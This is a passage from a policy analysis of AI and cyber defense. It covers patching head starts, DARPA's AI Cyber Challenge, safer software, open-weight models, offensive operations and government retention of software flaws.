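The share of machines still exposed after *t* days is then 0.5 to the power of *t*/30. After a 30-day head start, 50% are still exposed, or 5,000 machines. After 90 days, the share is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, which is 1,250 machines.

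The next table changes one assumption at a time. It includes a 13-day head start because that is how long companies with early access to GPT-5.6 had.

| Assumption | Exposed after 13 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half patched every 30 days | 74% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Half patched every 55 days, as in Verizon's 2024 report | 85% | 69% | 32% |
| Half every 30 days, but the patch takes 30 days to write | 100% | 100% | 25% |
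| Half every 30 days, but a fifth of machines can never be patched | 79% | 60% | 30% |

A 13-day head start therefore does little by itself for the operators of these machines. Each extra month protects fewer machines than the one before, but the third month still protects 1,250 in the original example.

The third assumption is the most likely to fail, because a published patch can reveal the flaw even to attackers with a weaker model. About 89% of the machines would still be exposed if those attackers built an exploit in five days, Mandiant's average for 2023. A head start would still help, because attackers are unlikely to build exploits for every patch when makers publish hundreds at once, but it would protect fewer machines than the table shows.

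Governments also can't extend a head start indefinitely. According to CyberScoop, the Five Eyes agencies expected abilities like those of the restricted models to become broadly available within the year, despite companies' efforts to limit access. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months suggests a similar limit.

Australia, by contrast, has told its own agencies that they do not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should get the security basics right first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. This is good advice for a department that mostly runs other people's software and would gain little from finding a new flaw in a word processor, but it does not apply to the word processor's maker, which can protect millions of customers with one patch.

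### Faster repair

AI could also help defenders by shortening the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. The best public test of this is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held over two years.

Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Each had built a system that combined language models with conventional tools for analyzing programs. The systems had to work without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs of the kind that critical infrastructure relies on, and the systems analyzed 54 million lines of code. A team scored points for proving that a flaw existed, and more for a patch that removed it and left the program working.

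DARPA reported these results for the seven systems together:

| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws that nobody had planted | 18 | 11 |

The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost an average of about $152 per task. The cost figure does not show the price of a successful repair, but it suggests that computing costs would not stop a software maker from checking its code regularly. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, so a similar contest today would probably produce better results.

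The teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software. Attackers can use the parts that find flaws, but the parts that write patches mainly help defenders. This makes research on repair a fairly safe way to give defenders an advantage, even when the results are public. The EU's planned Grand Challenge on AI-assisted repair could build on these systems.

The contest did not test what happens after a patch is ready, when developers must review it and operators must install it. The European Commission wants operators to be able to patch complex systems quickly.

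To do this, a power company needs ordinary equipment and security measures as well as AI. With a spare controller, for example, its engineers could update one machine while the other keeps running. A firewall rule that blocks the known attack could protect a machine until its next planned shutdown. Project YATA-Shield also asks Japanese operators to reduce the risk promptly when they do not install a patch.

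### Tools for weak operators

A ransomware gang usually doesn't care which hospital it attacks, so if one buys better defenses, the gang can move on to the next. Giving tools only to the best-prepared hospitals may therefore redirect attacks without reducing them much. A government could do more for the country by helping the weakest ones, as the clause on rural hospitals and local utilities in Executive Order 14409 is meant to do.

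Measures to favor defenders are most likely to fail when a tool needs somebody to act on its findings. An AI program may detect an intruder in a clinic's network at 3 a.m., when the clinic's only IT worker is asleep. An agent that could respond by itself would help, but Chismon wrote in September that agentic defense was not yet ready to be relied on.

He advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports for staff. For riskier uses, the NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, a clinic might let an agent disconnect one office laptop overnight, but not the server that holds its patients' prescriptions.

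Weak operators may also get help last, because Project YATA-Shield starts with the financial sector and then extends to others. Banks are a sensible place to test an approach because they have the staff to report what goes wrong, and a failed bank could harm the whole economy. But a small water company needs the help sooner, and banks can already pay for much of it themselves.

### Safer software

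Software sold with fewer flaws needs fewer patches. This most helps the operators that are worst at patching, because they benefit just by buying the product.

Some changes remove many flaws at once. In older programming languages such as C, a mistake can let a program read or change memory it should not touch. Attackers use such mistakes to steal data or take control of the computer. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent most of them automatically. The Commission recommends this approach, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to design their products securely. Project YATA-Shield asks Japanese software makers to use AI to reduce flaws before release.

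AI could make both kinds of work much easier by testing new code and translating old code into safer languages. But whether this gives defenders a lasting advantage depends partly on whether a program has few enough flaws that they can all be found and fixed.

If a program has 50 serious flaws and its maker uses AI to find and fix 45 of them, an attacker with a similar model will have little left to find. If the program has thousands, the maker and the attacker may find different ones, and fixing 45 will hardly matter. Frequent updates can add new flaws as fast as the maker removes old ones. Small, stable programs, such as the software in a pump controller, are therefore better candidates for a thorough cleanup than a web browser that changes every month.

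The weak point is that change is slow, because old equipment stays in service for years and its maker has little reason to rewrite software it no longer sells. Governments could speed up the change by paying to replace equipment where a failure would do the most harm.

### Higher costs for attackers

Defenders can also gain an advantage if attacks become more expensive or more dangerous for the attacker. The White House strategy promises to raise the costs of aggression, destroy criminals' infrastructure and deny them safe places to live and to move their money. It cites the seizure of $15 billion from online scammers as an example. Executive Order 14409 also makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

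AI has changed which parts of an attack are worth making harder. The median successful attack on AISI's hardest network cost $168 in computing, so finding a way in was no longer the expensive part. A ransomware gang still has to collect the ransom, launder it and stay out of prison, and AI helps less with these tasks. Police and financial regulators may therefore contribute more to cyber defense than they used to.

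But many attackers live in countries that will not arrest them, and some work for those countries' governments. The approach works best against criminals who want money, because they need banks or cryptocurrency exchanges that follow the law. It does much less against a military unit that plans to cut off a city's electricity.

### Policies that may help attackers

#### Support for open-weight models

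Both the US and the EU encourage open-weight models. An attacker can remove the safeguards from such a model, and its developer cannot monitor it for misuse or withdraw it. The NCSC blamed cheap open models for part of the rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026.

The 2025 US plan gives several reasons for supporting open models. Startups can adapt them without relying on one supplier, and researchers often need a model's weights for rigorous experiments. Businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send to another company. Open models could also become global standards, and the US wants those standards to be American. The plan lets developers decide whether to release a model openly.

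Open models can also help defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers to search medical systems for flaws, without sending confidential information elsewhere or depending on a foreign government's permission. The Commission supports using open models for defense, but acknowledges that criminals will get better models as the gap between open and closed ones narrows.

Open models conflict directly with giving defenders a head start only when they are as capable as the restricted ones. If an open model is several months behind, software makers have had time to patch most of the flaws it can find. Restricting only American models would also achieve little while Chinese developers release strong open ones. A reasonable compromise would be to support open models in general but ask developers to delay an open release that is much more capable than what attackers can already download.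 The US has no such policy, since its framework doesn't cover open models.

#### Growth in offensive operations

The White House strategy promises to use the full range of American offensive operations and to "unleash the private sector" with incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) opens with those incentives.

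The administration argues that ordinary Americans and companies should not have to fend off foreign militaries and criminal groups alone. Shutting down a gang's servers also protects potential victims who never install patches.

Critics worry more about what offensive operations replace than about the principle behind them. *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026) describes a decisive pivot toward offense during deep cuts to CISA. Offense and defense compete for some of the same specialists. Offense also attracts more attention, because a successful operation against a foreign gang makes news, unlike a successful patch.

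Involving companies also risks harming bystanders. If a security firm's AI agent traced an attack to a clinic's server that the attackers had hijacked, disabling the server would harm the clinic's patients. The strategy does not explain what companies would be allowed to do, who would approve it or who would pay for mistakes. Japan's law requires an independent panel to authorize action against a server, which is slower but offers some protection against such mistakes.

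Australia is also investing in both offensive and defensive cyber operations. The Australian Signals Directorate's Redspice program uses AI to support both and to process data, according to The Strategist, a commentary site. The directorate reports significant progress, but there are few public metrics, so taxpayers can't easily tell how much of the program protects Australian networks.

Disrupting an attack already under way seems easy to justify. The case for expanding disruption operations in general is weaker, because an operation that slows a gang for a month leaves the security flaws in its victims' systems unfixed.

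#### Flaws that governments keep secret

Attackers can obtain the flaws that intelligence agencies keep for their own operations. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit stolen from the NSA. The WannaCry attack used it that May and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals and other health services.

Much of the damage from WannaCry happened because organizations were slow to install a patch that Microsoft had released two months before the attack. But the NSA had reportedly used the flaw it fixed for years before the patch, and an earlier warning would have given hospitals more time.

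Agencies have serious reasons for keeping some flaws secret. A flaw in a terrorist group's phones may be the only way to learn about a planned attack. Access to a foreign hacking unit's computers can also help defenders, because it may reveal the unit's next targets. If nobody else is likely to find a flaw, keeping it secret for a while does little harm.

The main dispute is over how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. In 2017, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, studied more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris used other data that year and estimated 15 to 20%.

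These rates apply to each flaw, so the risk grows with the number an agency keeps. Suppose it keeps ten for a year, and the discovery of one does not affect the chance of finding the others. At RAND's rate, the chance that somebody else finds at least one is 1 − 0.943¹⁰, or about 44%. At a rate of 15%, it is about 80%.

Frontier models probably raise the rate at which others find the same flaw, because many people can now search the same code with similar models. They also make it easier for an agency to replace a flaw it has disclosed. Both changes strengthen the case for telling the software's maker sooner. Faster patching does make each flaw that stays secret more valuable to an agency, which is an argument for keeping it, but hospitals and power companies would bear most of the risk.

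GCHQ's counterpart to the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process has a presumption in favor of disclosing flaws. Little information about the results of either process is public. In a report on fiscal 2023, the US government said how many flaws it had disclosed (39) but not how many it had kept secret.

Executive Order 14409 does not specify what happens to software flaws that the NSA finds while it has early access to a new model. The government could settle this by requiring the NSA to report those flaws to the software's maker unless senior officials approve an exception with an end date. It could also publish the number of exceptions each year without revealing the flaws.
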